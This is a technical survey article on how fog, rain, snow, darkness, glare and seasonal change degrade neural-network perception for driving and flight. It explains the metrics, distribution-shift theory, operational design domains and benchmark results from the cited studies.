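# Weather, season and lighting shift in learned perception for driving and flight

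## Learned perception and what a shift in conditions means

Self-driving cars, camera drones and aircraft that land by vision use neural networks to find people, lanes, obstacles and runways in camera images. Engineers train most of these networks on pictures from clear days. When the weather, season or light is different, the images change and the networks make more mistakes. Specialists call this change in the images a domain shift or distribution shift. The practical questions are how much accuracy a network loses in fog or at night, how much of that loss better training or extra sensors can recover, and how strongly a good result in one condition suggests that a system will work all year.

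A neural network used for perception is a function with millions of adjustable numbers that takes an image's colour values as input. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with labels people have given the image and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference. How well the network handles a snowy street therefore depends heavily on which streets were in the training set.

### Detectors, segmenters and their scores

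A detector takes an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a position and size, a class such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence score. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) divides modern detectors into two main types: two-stage networks, which first propose regions of the image and then classify them, and single-stage networks such as YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which predict boxes and classes in one pass. In aviation there may be only one class to find, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats runway detection this way. In *LARD 2.0* (2026), a set of runway images with benchmarks, later steps locate the runway's corners inside the box and use them to work out the aircraft's position and orientation, so a bad box causes errors in every later step.

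A segmenter assigns each pixel a class such as road, person or sky, producing a map with the same dimensions as the image. The map can show outlines that a box cannot, but it does not distinguish individual objects of the same class, so two pedestrians side by side form one "person" region.

Both kinds of network need a measure of how well a prediction fits the truth, and the usual one is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the area that they cover together:

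$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\text{predicted} \cap \text{true}|}{|\text{predicted} \cup \text{true}|}$$

Suppose a pedestrian fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and the union is 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The detector's box counts as correct under the common threshold of 0.5. If the box were 20 pixels off, the IoU would be 2,000 / 6,000, about 0.33, and the test would record a false alarm and a missed pedestrian.

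Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. If a set of images contains 20 pedestrians and the detector draws 16 boxes, of which 12 are correct, recall is 12 / 20 = 0.6 and precision is 12 / 16 = 0.75. Neither number means much alone, because lowering the cut-off, the confidence score below which the system discards a box, finds more pedestrians but usually lets in more false alarms. Average precision avoids the choice of a single cut-off by measuring the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off moves. Mean average precision (mAP) averages that area over the classes. The variant mAP50 accepts a box at an IoU of 0.5, while other variants average over several thresholds, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

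The standard score for segmenters is mean IoU (mIoU), which is computed over pixels for each class and then averaged over classes, so a rare class counts as much as the road. Pixel accuracy would be misleading. If people occupy 1% of the pixels and a segmenter misses all of them, it can still label 99% of the pixels correctly, but its IoU for "person" is zero.

### The assumption behind a test score

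Researchers normally hold back some of their labelled images, test the trained network on those, and take the score as a forecast of performance in use. The forecast depends on the assumption that the training images, the test images and the images the vehicle will encounter are independent draws from the same distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that developers often make this assumption, also called the closed-world assumption.

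Write x for an image and y for its correct labels. The joint distribution factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), where p(x) describes which images turn up and how often, and p(y|x) describes which labels are right for a given image. The expected error of a model h, with a loss ℓ that scores each mistake, is

$$\varepsilon(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y|x)}\,[\,\ell(h(x), y)\,]$$

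A test score estimates this quantity for the p(x) and p(y|x) that produced the test images. Ordinary generalization bounds limit how far a score from finitely many images can be from the true error, but only under those same distributions. Collecting ten times as many sunny test images therefore reduces uncertainty about the error on sunny days but not about the error in fog.

A change in the mix of conditions can by itself raise a model's average error. In an invented example, a model mislabels 2% of pixels by day and 20% by night. On a test set with 3% night images, its average error is 0.97 × 2 + 0.03 × 20, or about 2.5%. In a van that does 40% of its driving at night, the same model has an error of 9.2%. The test was sound and the model is unchanged, so the increase comes entirely from the difference in p(x), the distribution of input images.

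There is a line of theory, now two decades old, that tries to carry guarantees across such a gap. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) continues it. The aim is a bound on the error in the new conditions, ε_T(h), by the error in the old ones plus a measure of the shift:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \text{(measure of shift)}$$

This is useful for reasoning, but measuring the shift generally requires images from the new conditions. Measuring a change in p(y|x) also requires labels for those images.

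### Why clear daylight dominates the data

The 3% and the 40% in the example come from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving video with separate sets of labelled images for detection and for segmentation. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), which presents a dataset of street scenes in bad conditions, counts 1,346 images of adverse conditions among the 10,000 in BDD100K's segmentation set: 765 with snow, 345 at night, 213 with rain and 23 with fog. But night images make up 40% of the detection set. The rest of the segmentation set, more than 86% of it, shows what *ACDC* calls normal conditions, which are daytime with good visibility, no precipitation and no snow on the ground. *ACDC* describes Cityscapes, Vistas and KITTI, three other prominent driving datasets, as dominated by such images too.

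Part of the reason is that bad-weather images are hard to collect. Fog is unpredictable, and Hodge and colleagues point out that some data are too expensive or too dangerous to gather. But the contrast within BDD100K suggests that labelling is the greater constraint, at least for darkness. A bounding box takes only a few numbers, while a segmentation label requires a decision about every pixel, and many of those decisions are hard even for a person when the picture is dark or foggy. ACDC's professional annotators spent an average of 3.3 hours per image. BDD100K's annotators labelled adverse images by the same procedure as clear ones, which Sakaridis and colleagues say led to errors that make the labels unreliable. BDD100K is therefore less useful for training or testing in bad weather than the count of 1,346 images suggests.

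### Appearance, contents and lost information

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by which part of p(x, y) changes. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists covariate shift, label shift and concept shift. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays fixed. In a label shift, the frequency of the labels, p(y), changes while the look of each class, p(x|y), stays fixed. In a concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes.

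For objects that remain visible, a change in weather or lighting seems to be a pure covariate shift, in which p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. A cyclist in the rain is still a cyclist, and Hodge and colleagues use a vision model trained by day and deployed at night as their example of this type of shift. In the dark or washed-out parts of an image, however, p(y|x) can change too. A uniformly black patch in a daytime photograph is probably a shadow or a dark car, but at night the same patch could be road, hedge or a person in a dark coat. In practice, it is more useful to ask what has happened to the scene and the image than to classify the shift.

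Often the street holds the same objects, and only their colours, contrast and texture have changed. A person can still name everything in the picture, so the information is present, and suitable training images can in principle teach a network to use it. Adaptation methods have the best prospects with this kind of change.

The contents of the scene may change too. Fewer people cycle in heavy snow, for example, which can change a score even if the network recognizes each object as well as before. The earlier detector produced 12 correct boxes and 4 false alarms in a scene with 20 pedestrians, giving a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.75. If only 5 pedestrians are out on a snowy day, the detector finds 3 of them at the same recall. If the 4 false alarms remain, precision drops to 3 / 7, or 0.43, even if the snow doesn't degrade the image at all. Comparing a sunny test set with a snowy one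 from different streets mixes this effect with the effect of the weather on the camera.

Finally, the image may have lost the information. An invalid region is a part of an image so degraded that a person cannot tell from that image alone what it shows. To label such regions at all, Sakaridis and colleagues gave their annotators a clear-weather photograph of the same place and the video around the frame. Many older theories cannot even express the problem, because they assume a labelling function y = f(x) with one right answer for each input. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* instead lets y vary for a given x, and with that step the limit is easy to state. For an input x, no classifier can have an error rate below

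$$1 - \max_y\, p(y|x)$$

Suppose that black patches of a certain kind are road in 60% of cases, a parked car in 30% and a person in 10%. If the rest of the image offers no clue, the most accurate rule is to answer "road" every time. This rule is wrong 40% of the time and misses every person. Training can't lower the error rate below 40%, but adding an earlier video frame, a radar echo or a map can, because these provide information that the single image lacks.

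### Source, target and what the model may train on

In research on these shifts, the source domain is the set of conditions for which labelled training images exist, usually clear daylight. The target domain is the set of conditions in which the model must work. A source-only model is trained on the source domain and tested directly on the target domain. Its score measures how well a model performs when nothing is done to handle the change in conditions.

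The supervised reference, at the other end, is a model trained with labels from the target conditions. Many papers call it an oracle, which is too strong a name because more labels or a better network could raise its score. The ACDC paper includes versions trained with 100, 200 and 1,600 labelled images.

Most of the methods fall between these two. In unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA), the model trains on labelled source images and on unlabelled images from the target conditions, which are much cheaper because nobody has to annotate them. Domain generalization forgoes target images altogether and relies on training that is broad enough to carry over to unseen conditions. It is the harder task, and closer to the situation of a manufacturer that cannot foresee every kind of weather. A convenient summary of an adaptation method is the share of the gap it closes:

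$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{adapted} - \text{source-only}}{\text{supervised reference} - \text{source-only}}$$

If the source-only model scores 40 mIoU, the reference 70 and the adapted model 55, the method has closed half the gap. The fraction is negative when adaptation makes the model worse, which sometimes happens.

### The operational design domain and the limits of the subject

How much these shifts matter for a vehicle depends on where and when its maker intends it to run. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions in which a system is designed to operate. A robotaxi's ODD might be a named city, by day and night, in rain but not in snow. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes its definition from SAE J3016, the car industry's standard terminology for driving automation. The European Commission's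 *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines the term in nearly the same words and includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended several neighbouring definitions but not this one.

According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), the standard ISO 34503 sorts the contents of an ODD into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes an operational domain, which describes the conditions for the whole system, from a more detailed ODD, which describes them for the machine-learning part. Engineers select, collect and prepare data according to this ODD, and EASA regards a correct and complete ODD as a precondition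 for adequate training data. EASA (2026) has since released a new issue of this guidance for comment.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an operational design domain (ODD) only approximates real conditions. Ranges for single parameters can be easy to set. For example, the paper defines a rainy night as a time between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. with precipitation and cloud cover above zero. The dependencies between parameters are harder to specify, and the paper singles out weather as a process that makes them almost impossible to define in advance.

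An ODD also does not guarantee that the training data match it. When *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* checked a runway dataset against a written ODD, only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, fell within it. It is more dangerous when the ODD permits conditions that the training set barely contains. If a car's ODD included fog and its segmenter were trained on BDD100K, the segmenter would have had 23 foggy images to learn from. Hodge and colleagues warn that safety guarantees lapse outside the ODD, but they also identify an area within it that the model does not adequately cover.

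Weather, season and lighting shift concerns natural conditions outside the vehicle. Other causes of shift can do similar damage but are separate problems, such as a camera that begins to blur, a sensor mounting that works loose, or a move to a new country, as when a car designed for American roads ends up in Britain. Replaced cameras, worn or dirty sensors, and deliberate tampering, such as stickers on a road sign, also fall outside it. The 2022 EU regulation similarly distinguishes hazards caused by malfunctions from hazards that arise without any system fault, and it names fog, rain, shadows and sunlight among the causes of the latter. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because a raindrop on the windscreen is weather but the road salt it leaves behind is dirt, and both may blur the camera's view of a pedestrian.

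## How fog, rain, snow, darkness and glare damage an image

A pixel's value depends on how much light an object sends towards the camera, how the air changes that light, and how the lens and sensor handle it. Darkness reduces the light an object sends, fog changes it on the way, and glare does most of its damage inside the camera. Rain acts at almost every stage, because water falls through the air, lies on the road and sticks to the lens. Where the damage happens largely determines whether the pixels still contain enough information for a better-trained network to find the object.

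### Fog

Fog is a suspension of tiny water droplets that deflect light. Some of the light from a pedestrian's coat never reaches the camera, while daylight from other directions bounces off the droplets into the camera's line of sight. Koschmieder's law, a century-old model that most fog simulators still use, combines the two effects:

$$I = R\,t + L\,(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Here R is the brightness a pixel would have in clear air, I is its brightness in fog, and L is the brightness of the fog itself. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that gets through. It shrinks exponentially with the distance d, at a rate that depends on the fog's density, β.

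Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, derive the usual rule of thumb for β from the meteorological definitions of visibility and fog. Visibility is the distance at which t has dropped to 0.05, which is −ln(0.05)/β, or about 3/β. Fog is defined as visibility below 1 km, which corresponds to a β of at least 0.003 per metre.

The loss of contrast follows directly. For two points at the same distance, the L terms cancel:

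$$I_1 - I_2 = (R_1 - R_2)\,t$$

For example, a β of 0.02 per metre gives a visibility of 150 m. At 50 m, t is e⁻¹, so 37% of the contrast remains, and at 100 m only 14% does. If, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a dark coat has a value of 0.10, the road behind it 0.40 and the fog 0.85, then at 50 m the coat appears at 0.57 and the road at 0.68. At 100 m they appear at 0.75 and 0.79, both close to the fog's 0.85.

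Fog also fades colours. Its droplets are large compared with the wavelength of light, so they scatter all colours about equally. This makes fog look white or grey and shifts the colours of objects seen through it towards grey. When Mohamed and Huang averaged the colour of the fog in more than 2,000 real daytime photographs, the red, green and blue values were nearly the same.

Small distant objects disappear first because distance reduces both their size in the image and their contrast. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall is 34 pixels high at 50 m and 17 pixels high at 100 m. In the example above, doubling the distance therefore leaves a quarter of the pixels, each with little more than a third of the contrast. A network can detect a faint lorry by combining evidence from thousands of pixels, but a faint pedestrian covers too few pixels for this. Typical errors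 are missing a person or, in segmentation, merging a distant sign with the background.

Because the equation needs only a photograph and a distance for each pixel, researchers can add fog of any density to a fixed scene. Foggy Cityscapes does this for the Cityscapes driving images at three densities, which *SemOD*, a paper on detection in bad weather, lists as visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 m. Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026), in *LiDSeg*, report the mIoU of many segmenters on these images:

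| Segmenter | Clear | 600 m | 300 m | 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiSeNetV2 | 69.1 | 60.9 | 58.8 | 54.2 |
| DDRNet | 77.8 | 66.1 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| SegFormer | 81.0 | 70.5 | 66.1 | 62.3 |
| Mask2Former | 83.5 | 76.2 | 74.5 | 70.8 |
| LiDSeg with DDRNet | 76.9 | 76.2 | 75.6 | 74.1 |

For the first four networks, more than half of the total drop in score occurs in the thinnest fog, where an object 50 m away still has 78% of its contrast, so lost information can hardly be the main cause there. LiDSeg, which was trained on pairs of clear and foggy versions of the same image, drops less than 3 points even in the densest fog, so most of the information a segmenter needs must still be in the pixels.

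That conclusion holds for simulated fog, which probably damages an image less than real fog does. The simulation multiplies the clear photograph by t, which shrinks its sensor noise along with its contrast. In real fog, the contrast shrinks before the light reaches the sensor, so the noise the sensor adds is not reduced.

A fog chamber avoids this problem because a real camera photographs real droplets. Segonne and Duthon (2023), in *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, set up a 30-metre chamber in Clermont-Ferrand to look like a street, with a parked car, trees, road signs and a picnic table. A hundred pedestrians walked a fixed route in clear air, medium fog and dense fog. Some wore winter clothes, and some carried objects such as an open umbrella or a snowboard. Segonne and Duthon ran the detector YOLOv3 on these images and on copies of the clear images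 with fog added using Koschmieder's law. The detector's scores in real and simulated fog differed by less than 10%.

This supports the equation well, but only over short distances. In fog with a visibility of 150 m, an object at the far end of a 30-metre chamber would keep 55% of its contrast, so experimenters need much denser fog. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019), an older camera comparison in Clermont-Ferrand, used visibilities from 10–20 m up to 50–60 m. A chamber of this size is too short to reproduce a pedestrian fading from view at 100 m.

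From January 2022 to March 2024, Britain's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office observed fixed outdoor targets up to 250 m away with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Visibility at the site was below 1 km for 206 hours. In *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) found that sensor performance varied with visibility or rain rate in several cases. But water on the sensor windows and targets made the relationship so unclear that they had trouble identifying how severe the weather must be before a sensor becomes untrustworthy.

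Visibility may also be the wrong measure for sensors, since it describes what a human eye can make out. *Impact of Rainfall on the Detection Performance of Non-Contact Safety Sensors* refers to earlier experiments in which fog that people could barely see severely degraded some optical sensors. An operational design domain that permits driving "above 200 m visibility" may therefore give less assurance about sensor performance than it appears to.

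### Rain

Most raindrops in a camera's view are too far away to appear individually. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, calculated that in rain of 50 mm an hour only 1.24% of the drops cover a pixel or more. The others merge into a veil that behaves like thin fog. For a rain rate r in millimetres per hour, the transmission in their model is

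$$t = e^{-0.312\, r^{0.67}\, d}$$

where d has to be in kilometres to give plausible results. At 50 mm an hour, 65% of the contrast survives over 100 m, which corresponds to a visibility of about 700 m. Even at 200 mm an hour, an extreme storm, the visibility is still about 280 m. As far as the air is concerned, heavy rain is a milder problem than moderate fog.

The few raindrops close to the camera leave streaks because they move while the shutter is open. Each drop collects light from a field about 165 degrees wide, which usually includes some sky, so a streak looks bright in front of a dark wall and vanishes in front of a pale cloud. Streaks create thin false edges across objects, but they cover a small part of the image and appear in different places in the next frame.

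Water on the ground changes how the road reflects light. Dry asphalt scatters light in all directions and looks evenly grey. A film of water fills its pores, making the surface darker and partly mirror-like, so headlights, shop windows and other cars appear upside down in it. Reflected sky can hide lane markings, and a detector may draw a box around a car's reflection.

Drops on the lens or windscreen are the most persistent problem. They are too close to be in focus, and each one spreads light from elsewhere in the scene over a blurred patch that stays until the drop is removed. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) reports that windscreen droplets strongly degraded a pedestrian classifier, and gives this as a reason carmakers put the front camera behind the area the wiper sweeps.

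*Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, 2019) is the best-known attempt to vary rain over a fixed scene, though the networks it tested are now several years old. Halder and colleagues simulated the paths of individual drops and painted the resulting streaks and veil onto clear photographs. In the extended study, Tremblay and colleagues rendered the same images with rain at 5, 25, 50, 100 and 200 mm an hour. They tested six detectors on 7,481 images from KITTI and six segmenters on 2,995 from Cityscapes.

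In rain of 200 mm an hour, every detector lost at least 12% of its clear-weather score, and three lost 25–30%. The segmenters lost much more, around 60% in strong rain, but the two groups were tested on different images and scored with different metrics, so the comparison is only suggestive. Rain also changed the rankings, as ESPNet was among the three best segmenters in clear weather but lost 85% of its score in the heaviest rain and came last.

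These images had rain in the air over a dry street. To add wetness, Tremblay and colleagues used a second network trained to make dry scenes look rainy. The wet look alone harmed the detector YOLOv2 about as much as simulated streaks and veil at 100 mm of rain an hour, and the combination was worse than either. Wetness may not account for all the harm, because the network had learned from photographs with drops on the lens, and it blurred the whole picture.

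No falling rain was visible in the real rainy photographs tested, which came from the nuScenes driving dataset. They showed dark skies and unfocused drops on the lens, and YOLOv2's mAP on them was about half its value on clear images. (The paper's text reports a fall from 32.5 to 16.3, but a table reports a fall from 24.7 to 11.1.) The clear and rainy photographs show different streets, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with rain. Still, simulators that concentrate on rain streaks seem to reproduce the least important of rain's effects on an image.

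A small experiment in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) isolates the effect of water on the lens a little better. It used a nozzle that blows drops off a camera. A network detected a pedestrian 100% of the time without rain, 8.3% in rain, and 41.6% in rain with the air jet running. These are averages over ten-second intervals from one outdoor session, so the exact percentages mean little. But detection rose fivefold even though the jet cleared only the lens and left the rain in the air.

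Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, used a test road in Virginia with towers that produce artificial rain. A car drove towards a red saloon and a dummy pedestrian while its camera recorded them at distances from 4 to 250 m. For each detector, they estimated the farthest distance at which its boxes were reliably accurate and confident, and averaged this over a range of thresholds for "reliably". The table gives the mean of their results for five detectors:

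| Target | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night with street lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 80 m | 61 m | 23 m | 29 m |
| Pedestrian | 22 m | 19 m | 12 m | 7 m |

Daytime rain shortened the distance for the car by about a quarter on average, but the loss ranged from 5 m for DyHead to 48 m for Deformable DETR. One detector did better on the pedestrian in the rain, though each condition has only a few hundred images of one dummy.

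The rainfall rate is also uncertain, because the paper gives 64 mm an hour in its main text but 20 and 40 in its supplement. Artificial rain is uneven, so even a single correct figure would be a simplification. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) maps the rain beneath a set of nozzles so that testers can calculate how much rain a car meets along its path, instead of relying on the machine's setting.

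### Snow

Falling snow and snow on the ground damage images differently, and either can occur without the other. Flakes fall on a bare road when a snowfall begins, and the road may stay white for days after it ends.

Snowflakes are opaque, fall more slowly than raindrops and are usually larger. A flake near the camera appears as a pale, blurred blob that can cover a face or a traffic light, while distant flakes form a veil much like fog. Flakes keep moving, so an object that one hides is usually visible again in the next frame.

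Snow on the ground changes R in the fog equation, the light that leaves the scene. The edge between road and pavement is normally visible because the two surfaces differ in colour and texture and the kerb casts a thin shadow. Snow makes both surfaces white and fills in the step at the kerb. Enhancing the contrast can't restore the edge, since the pixels on both sides now receive the same light. Tyre tracks add dark lines that resemble lane markings or kerbs. A segmenter may then label the pavement as road or follow the tracks. White ground also causes a camera's automatic exposure to darken the picture, leaving people and cars as silhouettes.

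Test facilities can imitate falling snow more easily than snow on the ground. *Impact of Rainfall on the Detection Performance of Non-Contact Safety Sensors* describes a chamber built to mimic the reduced visibility of snowfall. It works at room temperature, so it has no snow-covered kerbs.

Fixed outdoor cameras capture both, because they record the same place before and after the snow. *Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of this kind, in which 16% of the degraded images show snow and the rest show blur, darkness, haze or glare. The paper reports scores only for all five conditions together, but they still give reason for caution when comparing different places. One network, SegFormer-B5, scored 65.7 mIoU on the validation scenes and 49.9 on the test scenes. That gap of about 16 points is as large as the loss many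 segmenters show between clear air and dense simulated fog.

### Darkness

Photons arrive at a sensor at random, so if a pixel collects N photons on average, the count typically varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. This variation is called shot noise. A pixel might collect 10,000 photons by day, with noise of 100, or 1%, but only 100 photons at night, with noise of 10, or 10%. If a coat is 5% darker than the hedge behind it, the difference is 500 photons by day, which is five times the noise, but only 5 photons at night, which is half the noise. Brightening the image afterwards doesn't help, because it amplifies the difference and the noise equally.

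A camera can collect more photons with a longer exposure, but this blurs anything that moves across the image. If a car is driving at 50 km/h towards a road sign that is 10 m ahead and appears 500 pixels from the centre of the image, the sign moves across the image at about 700 pixels a second. It smears over less than a pixel in a daytime exposure of one millisecond, but over 21 pixels in a night exposure of 30 milliseconds, which makes it unreadable. Shortening the night exposure reduces the blur but adds noise, so night images often have some of both.

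Artificial lighting makes night images unevenly bright, so a network cannot correct them just by rescaling the brightness of the whole picture, as it largely could if the dimming were uniform and enough light remained. Headlamp light falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a person at 40 m receives about a quarter of the light that a person at 20 m does. Dipped beams point downwards and may show a pedestrian's legs but not the head. Street lamps create bright pools with dark gaps between them, tint surfaces, and cast several shadows where the sun would cast one. An oncoming car may appear as two dazzling discs, with almost none of the painted body and dark windows that are visible by day.

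Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2020), in *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, consider night a greater challenge than fog for this reason. Consistent with this, Leta and colleagues found that the difference between clear and degraded images had a correlation across image channels above 0.8 in fog, rain and snow, but only about 0.5 at night. A simple correction that treats all channels alike is therefore less suitable at night.

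In the Virginia test, switching on street lamps during a rainy night helped four of the five detectors find the car from farther away, but all five did worse on the pedestrian. The pedestrian was a dummy wearing a plastic poncho to keep it dry, and Jiang and colleagues had noticed in pilot runs that the poncho produced a halo that made the dummy easier to see. Perhaps the lamps weakened that effect. The test can't show how much of the night-time loss comes from darkness, because it included no night runs without rain.

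### Glare

Each pixel of a sensor can hold a limited amount of charge. When light from the sun or a headlamp fills a pixel, it saturates and outputs its maximum value. A cyclist at 1.2 times the saturation brightness and a wall at 3 times that brightness both appear pure white, and no later processing of that image can recover the difference. Fog, by contrast, shrinks differences in brightness without reducing them to zero.

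A bright light source also degrades parts of the image away from the source. Its light reflects between the glass surfaces of the lens and scatters off dust and scratches, causing lens flare, which appears as streaks, coloured spots and a pale haze. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of emergency-vehicle lights, notes that earlier work mostly measured flare's effect on image quality and rarely its effect on detectors. In examples from *FlareX* (2025), flare caused a detector to miss bicycles and motorcycles and, in one case, to label bicycles as motorcycles.

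A low sun combines these problems. It appears close to the road ahead and the traffic lights above it, and it lights up specks on the windscreen. The camera shortens its exposure to compensate, which makes the shaded side of the street noisy in the image. The appearance of glare depends on each camera's shutter speed and exposure (Esfahani, 2021, *Robust Glare Detection*). Lamps and reflective surfaces also cause glare, which affects drones as well as cars.

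High-dynamic-range (HDR) sensors recover part of the loss. A single exposure of an ordinary sensor covers a brightness ratio of very roughly 1,000 to 1, while a street with the sun or a headlamp in view can exceed 1,000,000 to 1. An HDR sensor either combines short and long exposures or splits each pixel into a more sensitive area and a less sensitive one. The short exposure preserves the shape of a lit traffic light, and the long one makes a person in the shadow beside it visible.

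An HDR sensor can't remove flare, because the stray light has already mixed with the light from the objects by the time it reaches the sensor. Combining exposures can also produce doubled edges if something moves between them.

*GLARE* (2022), the first dataset devoted to traffic signs in sun glare, contains 2,157 images from American dashcams. Detectors trained on ordinary images of signs reached an average mAP of 19.4 on it, while detectors trained on glare images reached 42.3. Much of the loss must therefore come from unfamiliarity, and less of it from saturation than one might expect. The glare images used for training came from the same collection as the test images, so some of the improvement probably came from familiarity with the cameras and roads rather than with glare.

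Glare can cause failure by making the whole image worse or by hiding the one road user who matters, and neither dashcam images nor most simulations separate the two. To test them separately, Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, took 688 nuScenes scenes in which a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist was in the car's path, no more than 35 m away. In each scene they painted artificial glare either over that road user or, at the same height and strength, on the far side of the image. AutoVLA, a model that turns camera frames and a navigation command directly into a driving plan, then planned the next five seconds. A plan counted as a collision if it overlapped with the recorded positions of the road users.

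AutoVLA's plans collided in 16.1% of the clean scenes, which is already a high rate. The rate was 15.7% with glare away from the road user and 19.9% with the same glare over the road user. Stronger glare over the road user raised it to 20.9%. When this strong glare affected only the latest of the four frames that AutoVLA receives, the rate was 16.6%, which is not statistically different from the clean rate. The three earlier frames evidently provided enough information. AutoVLA also did not plan more cautiously in response to glare. Of the plans that collided only because of the strong glare, 86% went farther than the plan for the clean scene.

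Guo and Song conclude that glare away from the hazard leaves the plan unchanged. This describes AutoVLA better than Qwen-Drive, another model they tested. When glare hid the road user, Qwen-Drive slowed down and its collision rate barely rose. But weaker glare on the far side of the image raised its collision rate by 2.8 percentage points, a statistically significant change. The positions where glare is harmless may therefore differ between systems.

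The same experiment also applied rain and fog to the whole image. Simulated rain streaks with a mild veil raised AutoVLA's collision rate by a negligible 0.4 points. A dark patch over the road user, which imitated dirt or a film of water on the lens, raised it by 4.8 points. This again suggests that water on the camera matters more than water in the air.

Fog raised the collision rate by 4.1 points for AutoVLA and 8.7 for Qwen-Drive, but it had no significant effect on either in a separate set of about 600 scenes, so the size of the effect is doubtful. When Guo and Song applied a standard dehazing filter, AutoVLA's collision rate in fog fell to about its level on clean images. The filter made no significant difference when the patch covered the road user, because the patch left nothing of the road user to enhance.

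## How the seasons change a scene

The scene changes between a clear day in July and a clear day in January, even though the air and the lens distort the image no more in January. By then, trees have lost their leaves, verges and fields have turned from green to brown, snow may cover kerbs and lane markings, and the sun is lower.

### Leaves, colours and shadows

Leaves cause many perception errors by hiding objects. If a branch covers a stop sign from May to October, the image contains no trace of the sign, and training cannot recover it. Partial cover causes subtler errors. Suppose a hedge hides the lower 55 pixels of a pedestrian who is 100 pixels tall, and the detector draws a box of the right width around the visible 45. If the annotators marked the whole person, the IoU is 0.45, just below the usual threshold, so the test counts the pedestrian as missed even though the detector found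 the visible part.

When the leaves fall, houses, parked cars and signs behind the trees come into view, with thin branches in front of them. A detector trained only on summer images was never trained to reject this background, so it may produce more false alarms. Bare trees also make segmentation ambiguous, because many pixels inside a tree's outline show sky or wall between the twigs. A segmenter's score then depends partly on whether the annotators labelled those gaps as vegetation.

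Colour is another cue that changes with the seasons. A network that separates road from verge partly by the green of the grass loses that cue when the grass turns straw-coloured or a farmer ploughs the field beside it.

At noon in Toronto, the sun is about 70 degrees above the horizon in late June and 23 degrees in late December. A 10-metre tree casts a shadow of less than 4 metres in June and nearly 24 metres in December, long enough to cross a street. The shadow's edge can look like a kerb or a lane marking, and a person in a dark coat is harder to see inside it. The low winter sun also shines into a forward-facing camera for more of the day.

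### One railway in four seasons

The best way to measure these effects is to travel the same route in different seasons. Researchers who do this mostly study place recognition, which means finding the stored image that shows the same place as a new one, and localization, which means working out the camera's position. Place-recognition networks usually turn each image into a list of numbers, called a descriptor, and match a new image to the stored image with the most similar descriptor. Recall@1 is the share of new images for which this match is correct.

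The standard seasonal test uses footage made for television. *Single-View Place Recognition under Seasonal Changes* (2018) describes how the Norwegian broadcaster NRK filmed the 729 km Nordland railway from the front of a train in winter, spring, summer and autumn. The rails keep the camera on the same path, so almost none of the difference between two runs comes from a change of viewpoint. Sampling one frame per second and leaving out stations and tunnels gives 28,865 images per season.

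Kim, Jung and Kim (2026), in *What Should Visual Place Recognition Be Invariant To?*, tested eleven methods on Nordland. They used 27,592 summer images as queries, searched the same number of winter images, and accepted a match within 10 frames. They then made the test harder by adding summer images of other places to the database. A method that responds to season as well as place may prefer a wrong summer image to the right winter one. Since summer images from just outside the 10-frame limit can show part of the same view, Kim and colleagues also ran a version without any summer images from within 1,000 frames of the query. The table gives recall@1 in per cent for five of the methods:

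| Method | Winter images only | Summer images added | Only distant summer images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyLoc | 22.7 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| SALAD | 84.1 | 32.1 | 43.3 |
| BoQ | 88.5 | 44.4 | 54.4 |
| SelaVPR++ | 96.0 | 70.4 | 80.4 |
| SALAD-CM | 96.0 | 87.7 | 91.1 |

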